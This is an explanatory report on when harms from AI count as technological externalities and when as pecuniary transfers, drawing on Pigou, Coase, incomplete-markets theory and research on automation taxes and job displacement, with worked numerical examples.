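# Which AI harms are externalities and which are transfers

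## What an externality is, and why most price changes are not counted as one

In economics, an externality is an effect of one party's action on another for which the first party neither pays nor is paid. The standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the washing of the people next door. When deciding how much to produce, the owner considers the cost of coal and wages but has no reason to consider the damage to other people's washing, so the factory produces more smoke than its output justifies. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a landowner plants a forest that improves the climate of nearby farms.

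Economists divide externalities into two kinds. A technological externality, such as smoke, a poisoned river or an injury, directly changes what other people can produce or enjoy. A pecuniary externality works only through market prices, as when a wage falls because a cheaper substitute has appeared, or house prices rise because newcomers have moved in. Both kinds can cost people money, but when a price falls, buyers gain what sellers lose. This is a transfer, which leaves the total unchanged, so most economists do not treat a pecuniary externality as a market failure, and some would rather not call it an externality at all.

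Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in both ways. A translator may lose income because software does the work for less, and a bystander may suffer in an accident that an AI system causes. Neither agreed to the loss, and in everyday speech both might count as victims of an externality. But a tax that benefits society as a whole in the bystander's case can harm it in the translator's. *The Greatest Externality Story (N)ever Told*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, criticizes the typical undergraduate textbook for not distinguishing between the two kinds.

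### How economists came to separate them

A. C. Pigou made the idea central to the study of economic welfare. *The Economics of Welfare* (Pigou, 1920) compares what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to everyone. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer incidentally helps or harms others who cannot be charged for the help or compensated for the harm. Pigou wrote that factory smoke "inflicts a heavy uncharged loss on the community", and he listed damaged buildings and vegetables, laundry bills and the cost of extra artificial light. He said the state could remove the difference with "bounties and taxes".

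Pigou's account of externalities covered more cases than economists count now. One of his three groups of cases concerned industries whose growth changes the costs of the firms inside them, often only because the growth bids up the price of land or labour. Economists argued over this group from the 1920s to the 1940s. In 1931 Jacob Viner distinguished pecuniary from technological effects, and economists gradually stopped counting price effects as market failures. Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* recounts that the argument depended on the idea of rent, which in economics means pay or profit above the least that would keep a worker or firm in its present use. Suppose a growing wine industry pushes up the price of vineyard land. Growers who already rented land pay more for the same acres, the landowners receive exactly that much more, and the growers use no more land than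 before. Lagueux quotes Howard Ellis and William Fellner's 1943 conclusion that "rent is not a cost in social resources."

In *Two Concepts of External Economies*, Scitovsky (1954) restated the distinction for the theory of competitive markets. Berta (2017) explains in *On the definition of externality as a missing market* that an externality in that theory is a direct interaction between producers or consumers that has no price. Scitovsky kept a second, pecuniary concept for the study of industrialisation in poor countries. According to Laffont (1975), in *Note historique sur les effets externes*, Scitovsky later conceded in private letters that economists could do without this second concept.

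Economists of the time wrote the distinction into their algebra with a semicolon. A laundry's output might be

x = F(l, c; s)

where l is labour and c is soap, both of which the laundry buys, and s is smoke from next door, which it does not. More smoke means fewer clean shirts from the same labour and soap. If soap becomes dearer, the laundry's profit falls, but the function F stays as it was: the same inputs still clean the same number of shirts. Smoke is therefore a technological externality, and dearer soap at most a pecuniary one.

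Roland McKean of the RAND Corporation brought the two terms into the appraisal of public projects with *Efficiency in government through systems analysis, with emphasis on water resources development* (1958). If a new dam lets irrigated farms sell cheaper vegetables, an analyst who counts rival growers' losses against the dam must also count shoppers' savings in its favor, and the two largely cancel. In *Divergences Between Individual and Total Costs Within Government* (1963), McKean reported general agreement that "it is not desirable for people to take pecuniary spillover effects into account".

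Medema (2020), in *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*, found that economists wrote almost nothing about smoke and similar externalities between 1920 and the mid-1950s. When they returned to the subject, they mostly wanted to know which conditions for a perfectly competitive optimum externalities would violate. They returned to real pollution only later, when they took up environmental and urban problems.

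### A price cut and a smoking chimney

Suppose AI lowers the price of translation from $50 to $30 a page, and human translators, who used to sell 1,000 pages a month, now sell 400. They earn $20 less on each of those 400 pages, a loss of $8,000 a month.

For the other 600 pages, the loss depends on the supply curve, which shows the lowest price at which somebody will do each successive page. Here it is a straight line from $30 at the 400th page to $50 at the 1,000th. Whoever did the 401st page was paid $50 but would have accepted just over $30, so they lose nearly $20 when that page goes. The loss falls steadily to zero at the 1,000th page, which nobody would have done for less than $50. It averages $10 a page, or $6,000 in all, and is rent in the sense above.

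Buyers save $20 on each of the original 1,000 pages.

| | 400 pages humans still translate | 600 pages that go to AI | All 1,000 pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translators | −$8,000 | −$6,000 | −$14,000 |
| Buyers | +$8,000 | +$12,000 | +$20,000 |
| Total | $0 | +$6,000 | +$6,000 |

The price cut is a pure transfer on the 400 pages. The 600 pages also produce a net gain, because AI now translates them for $30 a page, while the translators' time was worth an average of $40 a page in its next-best use. Buyers will probably also order pages that are worth at least $30 to them but less than $50, so they gain at least $20,000. This calculation assumes that the AI translations are as good, that $30 covers the full cost of making them, and that translators can move to their next-best work without being idle for long. It also ignores missing insurance and limits on borrowing, which can cause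 a price change to reduce efficiency.

Now suppose the government treats the translators' $14,000 loss like smoke damage and taxes AI translation at $20 a page. The price goes back to $50, human translators do all 1,000 pages again, and AI sells none, so the tax raises no money. Translators recover their $14,000, but buyers lose at least $20,000. Making the AI company pay the translators damages would have much the same effect. The company sells at about cost, and the big gain has gone to its customers, so it cannot pay $14,000 out of its margin and would stay out of the market. Pigou had noticed that inventors often lose their extra reward to the public in this way, through lower prices.

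*A Tale of Two Externalities*, a pro-market essay on Libertarianism.org, extends the point to any seller who faces a new rival. If firms had a right to the profits they are used to, they could block new competitors and would spend money defending their market share. The essay's example is a lawsuit in which Chicago taxi companies claimed that the city had taken their property by letting Uber operate without taxi licences. Judge Richard Posner rejected the claim because the companies had no property right in future profits.

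Suppose instead that a factory's smoke costs its neighbours the same $14,000 and benefits none of them. The factory emits 140 tonnes, each of which does $100 of damage. It could remove the first 100 tonnes for $30 each, but the last 40 would cost $150 each. With no charge on smoke, it removes nothing. With a tax of $100 a tonne, it spends $3,000 to remove 100 tonnes and spares the neighbours $10,000 of damage, a net gain of $7,000. It still emits the last 40 tonnes and pays $4,000 in tax on them, which is a transfer to the treasury. On these numbers, the remaining smoke is worth tolerating, because removing it would cost $6,000 and prevent only $4,000 of damage.

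### Taxes, liability, insurance and bargains

The charge on smoke is a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the marginal cost an activity imposes on others, meaning the cost of one more unit. The tax is meant to internalise the harm by making whoever causes it bear the cost and so take it into account when making decisions. To set the tax, the government has to know roughly how much damage each unit does, which is easier for steady pollution than for rare disasters. Pigou's own examples included special taxes on alcohol and the British duty on petrol.

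Under liability law, a court orders whoever caused a harm to pay the victim afterward, and the prospect of paying gives people a reason to take care beforehand. Strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful, while a negligence rule makes them pay only if they were careless. Both rules work only if the victim can identify who caused the harm and that party has the money to pay.

Insurance collects premiums from many people and pays those who suffer a loss. By itself, this spreads the cost of harm without reducing the harm. Insurance can also reduce harm if the party creating the risk has to buy the policy and the insurer charges more for riskier conduct, because the premium then acts somewhat like a tax. Pigou described a similar arrangement in Britain. Where a district had an exceptionally high rate of sickness, the National Insurance Act let the extra expense fall on employers,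 local authorities or water companies whose neglect had caused the sickness.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase questioned whether any of these was always necessary. He wrote that most economists ask how to restrain A from harming B, but that this is "a problem of a reciprocal nature" because protecting B harms A. In one of his examples, repeated by Laffont, a factory does $100 of damage and could stop it with a $90 device, while the people affected could protect themselves for $40. A $100 tax on the factory would lead it to install the device, at more than twice the necessary cost.

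If the parties can bargain cheaply, they have an incentive to find the better solution themselves. Ruffin (1996), in *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy*, describes a railway whose sparks burn a farmer's crops. The railway earns $100 from one train a day and $150 from two; the farmer earns $150 from one field and $160 from two; each train destroys $60 of crops in each field. Their combined earnings after crop losses are highest, at $190, with one train and one field.

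If the railway must pay for the damage, the farmer gets full compensation for burnt crops and would plant the second field, so the railway pays the farmer $11 not to. The railway ends up with $29 and the farmer with $161. If instead the railway may burn crops freely, it would run the second train, so the farmer pays the railway $51 not to. The railway then has $151 and the farmer $39. The total is $190 under both rules.

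A Pigouvian tax can also bring the total to $190, but Ruffin shows that it may not. If the farmer has already planted two fields, the tax leads the railway to run no trains, and the total stays at $160. If the government gives the revenue to the farmer, the farmer again has a reason to plant too much. And if interest groups spend $60 lobbying for the $60 of revenue, the total drops to $130.

The result depends on bargaining being nearly free, which is plausible for one railway and one farmer but not for thousands of smokers and non-smokers. Once precautions and agreements cost something, the choice of liability rule also affects the total. In a variant of the same example, a firewall around each field costs $10 if the railway builds it and $20 if the farmer does. If the railway is liable, it builds two walls and runs two trains, and the farmer plants both fields. If the farmer is responsible,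 only one field is worth protecting. On Ruffin's figures, the total is $290 in the first case and $280 in the second. He concludes that theory alone gives no general case for or against government action.

### Efficient and fair

Economists call an outcome efficient when nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In practice, they often use a looser test, which is whether the total gains from a change exceed the total losses. Neither test gives a reason to prefer one division of the same total to another. In the railway example, the total is $190 under either legal rule, but the farmer gets $161 under one and $39 under the other.

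The translation case passes the looser test because buyers could pay the translators $14,000 and still be at least $6,000 ahead. The sale does not require them to do so, and usually they will not. The calculation also counts every dollar equally, although the loss may take a large part of a few translators' incomes while the gain is a small saving for each of several hundred customers. A person can accept that the price cut is efficient and still think it unfair to leave the translators with the loss. Taxes could fund separate help for them without blocking the cheaper translations.

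Medema notes that Pigou thought gains in output might not be worth having if they came at the expense of workers and the poor, once one counted the parts of welfare that money does not measure. Even *A Tale of Two Externalities*, which argues against any right to past profits, accepts that economics cannot tell anyone which property rights are just. Correcting a technological externality does not guarantee fairness either. After the smoke tax, the factory's neighbours still suffer $4,000 of damage, and the $4,000 of tax goes to the treasury unless the government decides to pass it on to them.

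## When a price change does make an economy less efficient

The case for disregarding price effects depends on people being able to insure and borrow freely. Where they cannot, a price change can make an economy less efficient even though every dollar one person loses goes to someone else.

### What a small price change does to welfare

Suppose a price changes by a small amount, Δp. Someone who sells s more units than they buy gains s × Δp dollars. For a net buyer, s is negative. People may also sell a little more or buy a little less in response, but they had already chosen the amounts that suited them best, so a small adjustment is worth almost nothing to them. If λ is the value of an extra dollar to a person, the effect on everyone together is

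ΔW = Σ λᵢ × sᵢ × Δp

where the sum runs over all people i. Whatever one person sells, another buys, so net sales add up to zero. If an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, the gains and losses therefore cancel exactly. Otherwise they need not. With one seller and one buyer, the effect is (seller's λ − buyer's λ) × s × Δp.

If one of two people values a dollar more simply because they are poorer, that is a matter of fairness. But price changes can make both of them better off if they disagree about how much more a dollar is worth in one situation than in another. If they could trade insurance and loans freely, they would trade until they agreed. The disagreement remains when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot insure against, or borrow through, some of the risks they face.

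Suppose Ana, a translator, sells 100 pages a year to Ben, a publisher. Next year is equally likely to be good or bad for Ana. In a bad year she loses her other income, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her as in a good year. A dollar is always worth the same to Ben, and Ana can't buy insurance against bad years. Now suppose the price of a page were $1 higher in bad years and $1.50 lower in good ones.

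| | Bad year | Good year | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in Ana's income | +$100 | −$150 | −$25 |
| What it is worth to Ana, in good-year dollars | +$200 | −$150 | +$25 |
| Change in Ben's income | −$100 | +$150 | +$25 |

Ana earns less on average but is better off, because the money comes when she needs it. Ben is better off too, even though nobody has translated an extra page. If Ana could have bought insurance, she would have bought enough that an extra dollar was worth no more to her in a bad year than in a good one. The same price changes would then only transfer $25 from her to Ben.

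Economists call the original outcome constrained inefficient because a planner could improve it even with the same markets missing. The planner cannot sell Ana insurance, but can influence what people produce, save or borrow before they know what kind of year is coming, and those decisions later affect prices.

### Missing insurance can make people too cautious or too bold

Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) worked out an example in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. Two equally large groups, A and B, each make one good, and everyone wants some of both. The future has two equally likely states. A member of group A can make 2 units in state 1 by preparing only for state 1, or 1 unit in state 2 by preparing only for state 2. For group B, these amounts are reversed. People divide their preparation between the two states, find out which one has arrived,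 and then trade at market prices. Nobody can buy a contract that pays out in only one state.

When people choose their own output, they make 1.115 units in their strong state and 0.4425 in their weak one, and their expected utility, an index of well-being, is 1.2091. If everyone took more risk, making 1.2035 units in the strong state and 0.3983 in the weak one, expected utility would rise to 1.2106 for both groups. Both groups gain because group A's extra output in state 1 makes its good cheaper when group B is poor, and group B's extra output does the same for group A in state 2. Individual producers ignore this effect because one person's output barely changes the price.

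Lee and Zeckhauser then changed the numbers so that group B was eight times as productive in state 1 as in state 2, while group A was equally productive in both. This time people took too much risk. Members of group A made about 0.70 units in state 1 and 0.30 in state 2. Both groups would have been better off if group A had moved to about 0.62 and 0.38 and group B had shifted slightly in the same direction.

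The examples prove that the inefficiency can occur, but they do not suggest that it is large. With the utility function Lee and Zeckhauser used (√x + √y), the gain in their first example is equivalent to about 0.25% more consumption.

The inefficiency also disappears when people have the same opportunities and the same luck, because they then have no risks to trade with one another. The argument therefore fits poorly with a recession that hits everyone alike. Lee and Zeckhauser expected it to apply most strongly to personal misfortunes unrelated to the general state of the economy, and noted that nobody sells insurance on a person's earning ability. A worker who loses a job to AI and cannot borrow while retraining is closer to the kind of case they had in mind.

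### Improving taxes "almost always exist"

In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) extended the result well beyond insurance. They asked whether a government could introduce a small tax, compensate households so that none was worse off, and still have money left over. If so, the original outcome was not efficient.

When they added everything up, the ordinary price effects cancelled. What remained were changes in things that people care about but take as given. Pollution is one. Another is the average quality of goods in a market where buyers cannot tell good from bad. Starting from no tax, the money left over changes with the tax rate t by

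dR/dt = Π − B

where Π is the gain in firms' profits from changes in those things, and B is the extra amount that households would have to spend to stay as well off. Unless Π and B happen to be equal, either a small tax or a small subsidy is an improvement.

Accident insurance is one example. An insurer cannot observe how careful each customer is, so it bases the premium on average care, and anyone who becomes careless raises everybody's premium slightly. A small tax on alcohol or a small subsidy for fire extinguishers can help, and the initial gain equals the fall in expected insurance payouts.

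The same reasoning applies when insurance markets are missing. If people can provide for the future only by holding one asset, their protection depends on what that asset will buy in each possible future. A change in future prices can make the asset better or worse protection, much as a change in average quality makes a product better or worse.

Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that taxes that would make an economy more efficient "almost always exist". The exceptions include economies where insurance would be useless because everyone is identical or nobody minds risk. They also noted more familiar reasons why the gains and losses from a price change may not cancel, such as monopoly and existing taxes. If a price change leads people to buy less of a heavily taxed good, the government loses revenue that no buyer or seller gains.

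Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that one person's decisions can matter even in a market so large that they hardly affect the price. In a market with ten times as many people, one person moves the price a tenth as much, but the change affects ten times as many others.

### Distributive and collateral externalities

Dávila and Korinek (2016), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, found that price effects cause inefficiency in two ways in economies where borrowers have limited access to credit or insurance.

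The distributive externalities that Dávila and Korinek describe follow the welfare formula. Their size depends on how differently two parties value money in a given situation, how much one sells to the other, and how far the price moves. Their sign can be positive or negative; "anything goes", as the paper puts it. A lower price makes matters worse if the seller is the party short of money, and better if the buyer is. For example, cheap AI translation hurts a translator who is behind on the rent but helps a struggling shop that needs its website in a second language.

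Collateral externalities arise when the amount someone can borrow depends on the market value of what they own. Suppose lenders will lend a company 60% of the value of its AI chips. If other companies rush to sell similar chips and the price falls by 10%, a company with $1 million of chips can borrow $60,000 less, even if it never meant to sell any. Buyers gain what sellers lose from the lower price, but nobody gains the borrowing capacity that the company loses.

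Companies that borrow heavily in good times ignore the collateral effect on others. As long as asset prices rise with companies' wealth, this effect therefore leads to too much borrowing, but it can lead to either too much or too little investment.

A crash in asset prices is not proof of inefficiency. In one of Dávila and Korinek's examples, borrowers have to sell assets at very low prices, but a planner could not improve the outcome because the borrowers had been able to insure themselves in advance and their credit limits did not depend on asset prices. Inefficiency can also occur without any forced sales.

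### When prices fail to move

Pecuniary externalities work through price changes, whereas an aggregate demand externality arises when prices do not move and one party's choice lowers total spending, and with it the sales or employment of others. Farhi and Werning (2016) developed a general theory of aggregate demand externalities in *A Theory of Macroprudential Policies in the Presence of Nominal Rigidities*. They first assumed complete insurance markets to rule out inefficient pecuniary externalities.

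Their theory applies only when prices or wages adjust slowly and the central bank cannot fully make up for this, for example because interest rates are already near zero or the country has fixed its exchange rate. In the simplest models, a central bank that is free to set interest rates can remove the problem, but it may not be able to in economies with several sectors, or where wages and prices both adjust slowly.

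One application is a credit boom. Households borrow from savers and later have to cut their spending to pay down their debts. If interest rates could fall far enough, savers would spend more instead. When rates have reached their floor and businesses are slow to cut prices, sales fall and people lose work. Each borrower considered what the debt would cost them, but not the sales that others would lose. A limit on borrowing during the boom can make the later slump milder.

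Farhi and Werning also derived the subsidy each person should get for holding money for use in a slump. It equals the sum, over all goods, of the share of an extra dollar the person would spend on each good times that good's "wedge". A wedge of 20% means that a dollar's worth of the good takes only 80 cents' worth of resources to produce, so the economy is making too little of it. If a borrower would spend 60 cents of an extra dollar on such goods and a saver only 10 cents, the borrower's subsidy should be 12% and the saver's 2%.

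This externality occurs even when insurance markets are complete, so better insurance markets would not remove it. In practice, an economy can have both aggregate demand and pecuniary externalities, and Farhi and Werning's formula for the subsidy still holds then.

### Is nearly every price change a market failure?

Stiglitz looked back on this work in a 2016 conference paper, *The Revolution of Information Economics*, and wrote that the conditions for inefficiency hold "essentially always". One could object that if every new product and every change in wages is a market failure, the term no longer helps a government distinguish the harm done by smoke from the harm that cheap translation does to translators.

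The theorem, however, is about whether some improving policy exists, not the size of the problem or the direction of the remedy. By the welfare formula, the effect is small if the price barely moves, people trade little, or they value money about equally. A price cut may even reduce an existing inefficiency. To justify taxing a particular activity, a government would have to know which friction matters and which way it works.

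That can be hard to find out. Carvajal and Polemarchakis (2008), in *Identification of Pareto-improving policies*, imagined a planner who knows every asset price and everyone's holdings, and wants to redistribute financial assets so that everyone gains. For almost any such plan, they could construct another economy with the same prices and holdings in which the plan has exactly the opposite effects. The planner cannot tell from the data which economy is the real one. Even a long record of prices, incomes and purchases may not be enough. The planner lacks λ, the value of an extra dollar to each person in each situation.

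An early version of the paper, *May lack of information be the real invisible hand?*, concludes that there are no grounds for calling the market inefficient if a planner could not plausibly obtain the necessary information.

Greenwald and Stiglitz's partial answer was that one effect is sometimes much larger than the rest, and a government can act on that effect alone. To judge a tax on alcohol, for example, it may only need to know the tax's net effect on accidents. But they admitted that there are no such simple prescriptions when an economy has several distortions at once, and that they had ignored politics.

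Making sure that nobody loses is also hard. According to Greenwald and Stiglitz, a government that knows there are ten classes of consumer, but not who belongs to which, generally needs more than ten taxable goods to do it. In *Pareto improving taxes*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2008) proved that taxes on goods, at the same rates for everyone, can make everyone better off in almost every economy with a certain type of externality. They too proved only that such taxes exist, so a government would still have to find them.

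The formulas of Dávila and Korinek and of Farhi and Werning generally give different tax rates for different people. Farhi and Werning acknowledged that governments may not have such a range of taxes. They thought that simple caps on loans, relative to income or house value, could be enough where the main division is between borrowers and savers.

The objection is therefore a good argument against using the theorem to justify taxes in general. It is much weaker where someone can identify the friction and measure its effect, as with credit limits that depend on asset prices.

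### Repairing the market or taxing the activity

If missing insurance causes the problem, Lee and Zeckhauser thought the best solution was to supply it, but they added that the absence of a market is evidence that creating one may be impossible. One reason, according to Stiglitz, is that a company knows more about its own prospects than an insurer does, so it will buy cover against low profits only on terms that would lose the insurer money. Public programmes can provide some of the missing insurance, and Lee and Zeckhauser mention unemployment insurance as an example.

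Fixing the market failure has a clear advantage over taxing the activity when the activity is valuable. For example, insurance against a fall in earnings would protect translators while keeping AI translation cheap, whereas a tax on AI translation would raise its price.

*A Market-Based Solution for Fire Sales and Other Pecuniary Externalities* (Kilenthong and Townsend, 2022) proposes a market in the price effect itself, similar to a market in pollution permits. In the paper's example, half the population is rich now and poor later, and the other half is poor now and rich later. If people could borrow and lend freely, everyone could consume the same amount in both periods. If they can't, those who are rich now can provide for the future only by storing goods. They all sell some of these goods later, which drives down the price.

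Under the proposal, people choose in advance among several exchanges, each with a different future price. To join one, they pay or receive a fee in proportion to how much they will buy or sell there. The fees make savers take their effect on the price into account. The government needs less information because it does not have to calculate taxes or quotas. But somebody has to run the exchanges and keep out anyone who has not bought the right to trade.

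Adding a market does not always help when other markets are missing. Stiglitz cites his work with David Newbery, in which they found that opening up trade between countries can make everyone worse off when insurance against risk is poor. He also argues that complex financial products, promoted as a way to share risk, can encourage gambling and make the financial system more fragile.

### A sorting test for any harm (own analysis)

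The test below is original to this report, though it combines conditions from the works cited with those of Pigou and Coase. It applies to one harm at a time because a single activity can cause several. For instance, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investment in AI capacity and separates a loss that arises through prices from the direct effect of a higher chance of a disaster that hits everyone.

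1. Does the harm reach the victim directly, as smoke does, or through a price?

2. If it comes through a price, who gains, and which friction stops the gains and losses from cancelling? The friction might be missing insurance, limited credit, hidden information, monopoly, an existing tax, or sticky prices that the central bank cannot offset. If nobody can name one, the loss is a transfer, and the case for helping the loser is one of fairness. If somebody can, the next step is to check whether the price change makes the inefficiency worse or better, and then whether repairing the friction would cost less than taxing the activity.

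3. If the harm is direct, could the victim have bargained or refused? A customer who knows that a product is risky can demand a lower price or go elsewhere, so the seller may already bear the cost. A bystander usually has no such chance.

4. Can a government or court tie a charge to the act that causes the harm? With smoke it can, because inspectors can measure emissions. Stiglitz contrasts this with harms from missing insurance and hidden information, which are spread across the whole economy. Where a charge is impractical, the alternatives include safety rules and compulsory insurance. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a government can use revenue from other taxes to pay for the regulators who enforce such rules.

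## Job loss: lower wages, slow reemployment and limited borrowing

When AI can do a job for less than a person charges, that person may have to accept lower pay, find other work or become unemployed. Economists use the term "displacement" for the loss of a job or task to a machine. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) describes a common view among economists that automation is beneficial despite displacement, and that governments should deal with the harm through redistribution, education and training. That advice makes sense if displacement only transfers income.

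### The case that job loss is a transfer

Accounting software may lower bookkeepers' wages. This effect is pecuniary because it comes through a price, the wage, and the software does not injure bookkeepers or make them slower at their work. Employers or their customers gain what the bookkeepers lose.

Bookkeepers who lose their jobs to software can also produce something else, so the economy gets their new work as well as the software's. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in an essay that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. George accuses pessimists of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the idea that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. Farm machinery eliminated roughly a third of US employment in the early twentieth century, but the workers moved into factories,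 offices and hospitals. By George's count, about 1 million bookkeepers lost their jobs to the spreadsheet, while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million. This history isn't wrong just because Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in the argument, having invested billions of dollars in AI.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) explain in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation in a fully competitive labour market always raises total consumption and average wages, although the groups whose work it replaces may earn less. Autor and Kausik (2026) also assume competition in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They prove that wages are highest at a certain labour share (the fraction of national output that goes to workers). This wage-maximizing share depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in the United States and eleven other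 industrialized countries, so further automation should raise wages there even as workers' share of output falls. By their estimate, the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

These results concern averages, and they depend on markets working well. In practice, workers may be slow to find new jobs and unable to borrow in the meantime. Wages may not be free to fall, and taxes may make a worker look more expensive than a machine.

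### Why firms may automate too fast

Automation can be efficient even when displaced workers are slow to find new jobs. Suppose a firm could replace a bookkeeper with software, and the bookkeeper could earn the same in another occupation but would lose $10,000 while switching. The bookkeeper would accept up to $10,000 less to stay, so the firm gains from buying the software only if it would save more than $10,000 at the current wage. The firm therefore takes the bookkeeper's loss into account, provided that the wage can fall and the bookkeeper can live on the lower wage.

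In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) study automation when displaced workers also have trouble borrowing. In their model, a firm uses two kinds of work and can automate only one. Automation lowers wages in that occupation and raises them in the other, because the two kinds of work complement each other. Workers in the automated occupation get chances to switch occupations at random times. Those who switch may spend a while unemployed or retraining, and they are permanently less productive in the new occupation because some of their skills do not carry over. Workers cannot insure themselves in advance against their occupation being automated.

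A displaced worker's income falls and then partly recovers, so the worker would like to borrow against higher future income. If moving to new work is slow enough and credit is tight enough, the worker reaches the borrowing limit and has to cut spending sharply. Both conditions are necessary. If workers could move at once, their loss would be permanent and they would have no higher future income to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, the timing of their income would not matter.

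The firm values future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who are not short of money. The gains from automation build up gradually as workers move to more productive jobs, but displaced workers lose income immediately, when they need it most. The firm has no reason to take this timing into account.

Suppose slower automation, combined with other labour market policies, would give a displaced worker $1,000 more this year and $1,050 less next year. Someone who can borrow and save at 2% would turn this down, because losing $1,050 next year is like losing about $1,029 today. But a worker who has run out of savings and expects better pay next year might value a dollar next year at only 80 cents today. For that worker, the $1,050 loss is like losing $840 today, so the change is worth $1,000 − $840 = $160.

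Here the gains and losses from a price change do not cancel because people value a dollar differently. In an early draft from January 2022, Beraja and Zorzi write that automation imposes pecuniary externalities on workers, which "do not net out" when displaced workers reach their borrowing limits. They also call the effect a pecuniary externality in the published paper.

Workers who change occupation have a similar effect on one another, since each new arrival slightly lowers the wage in the occupation they join. A government can use this effect to make some people better off and nobody worse off, by taxing automation and discouraging some displaced workers from moving. The tax helps displaced workers early on, and with fewer people moving, wages in the other occupation rise enough to compensate the workers already there.

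### A tax with no weight on equality

A government that cares about equality might want to slow automation anyway, because displaced workers are poorer than others. To exclude that motive, Beraja and Zorzi give each group of workers the weight

weight = 1 / ∫ e^(−ρt) u′(cₜ) dt

where cₜ is the group's consumption at time t, u′(cₜ) is the value of an extra dollar at that level of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The integral is the value of one extra dollar a year for ever. A poorer group values that dollar more and so gets a smaller weight, and the two effects cancel. Moving a steady income from one group to the other then leaves the government's measure of welfare unchanged, and only the timing of income matters. Even with these weights, a tax on automation raises welfare.

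In an October 2022 version of their paper, Beraja and Zorzi add that the policy lowers the present value of output. People still benefit because more of their income comes in the years when they value it most.

The reason for the tax disappears once workers have moved. Their incomes stop rising, so they no longer want to borrow, and they value future income as the firm does. New workers can choose either occupation when they start out, which eventually makes wages in the two equal again. The best policy is therefore to slow automation temporarily, without reducing its final level.

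To estimate the gains, Beraja and Zorzi matched a more detailed model to the US economy from 1980 onward. In the model, about 10% of workers change occupation each year, and a worker's first move lowers their productivity by 18%. Workers can save but not borrow, and those without a job receive unemployment benefits. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level with the tax and 16 years without it.

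| | Change in welfare, as a share of consumption |
| --- | --- |
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

Some people lose here because the government uses only the tax and does not compensate them. The overall gain is 0.2%, compared with 4% in the October 2022 version, or around 6% in that version for a government that values equality. One likely reason is that the published model matches how slowly wages in routine and other occupations drew apart after 1980. According to the published paper, the gains are larger if the wage gap opens faster.

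AI could displace workers faster than earlier machines did, which would strengthen the case for the tax. But Beraja and Zorzi expect their mechanism to matter most for people with little savings, such as cashiers and drivers. They note that language AI tends to affect better-paid, skilled workers, who can borrow more easily.

A government that could give displaced workers enough money at the right time would not need to tax automation. To help them as much as the tax does, it would have to pay them an average of about $19,000 each, at a total cost of roughly $1.1 trillion. The US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade is worth $27.6 billion over the same period. Another advantage of the tax is that the government need not know who has lost work to a machine. It must still know which investments replace workers, which Beraja and Zorzi admit could be difficult with AI. They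 also stress that many countries subsidise investment in equipment, so the right policy may be to reduce a subsidy temporarily instead of imposing a new tax.

### Jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere

The case for treating job loss as a transfer also assumes that wages can fall. In the translation example they could, so AI replaced translators only on pages it could translate for less than their time was worth. But a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's choice to pay extra to keep staff motivated may hold a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that firms may then replace people with machines that cost society more than the people did.

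Suppose a clerk earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, doing work worth $20. The $7 difference is a rent. A machine can do the clerk's job for $25 an hour in one case and $15 in another.

| Effect per hour | Machine costs $25 | Machine costs $15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm or its customers | +$2 | +$12 |
| Clerk | −$7 | −$7 |
| Total | −$5 | +$5 |

The firm buys the machine in both cases. The $25 machine is a waste, because it frees an hour of the clerk's time that is worth only $20 elsewhere. The clerk loses $7 in rent, of which $2 goes to the firm or its customers and $5 is wasted on the machine. If the clerk could agree to work for $24, both the clerk and the firm would be better off without the machine. This inefficiency occurs whenever the machine's cost lies between the wage and what the worker would produce elsewhere, even if workers find new jobs quickly and can borrow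 freely.

Firms save most by automating the jobs with the highest rents, which are wages above what the workers' time is worth elsewhere. They would therefore automate more high-rent jobs than low-rent ones even if a new technology could do both equally well. Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern across 500 demographic groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. Within exposed groups, automation reduced wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs that pay rents are more common. Exposed workers also moved out of jobs that people rarely quit, and low quit rates are another sign of rents. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' time was worth elsewhere.

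In the simplest version of their model, the net gain in productivity from automation is proportional to

ρπ − (ρ − 1)

where π is the average cost saving on the automated work and ρ is the average rent in the automated jobs relative to the average for the group. (This ρ is unrelated to the discount rate above.) The first term is the firms' saving and the second is the cost of moving workers to jobs where they produce less. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume a saving of 30%. With ρ at 1.35, the first term is 0.405 and the second 0.35, so the lost rents cancel about 86% of the saving.

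In their full model, which includes several industries and competition between groups of workers, the loss is 90% of the cost savings. On that estimate, 36 years of automation raised US productivity by only 0.3%, instead of the 3% the savings alone would have produced. The loss falls to 60% of the savings if ρ is 1.2. If ρ is 1.5, automation made the economy less productive.

The result is just as sensitive to the cost saving, and the inefficiency is worst when a machine is barely cheaper than the worker. If AI cut costs by 60%, lost rents would cancel only about 43% of the saving under the simple formula with ρ at 1.35 (own calculation).

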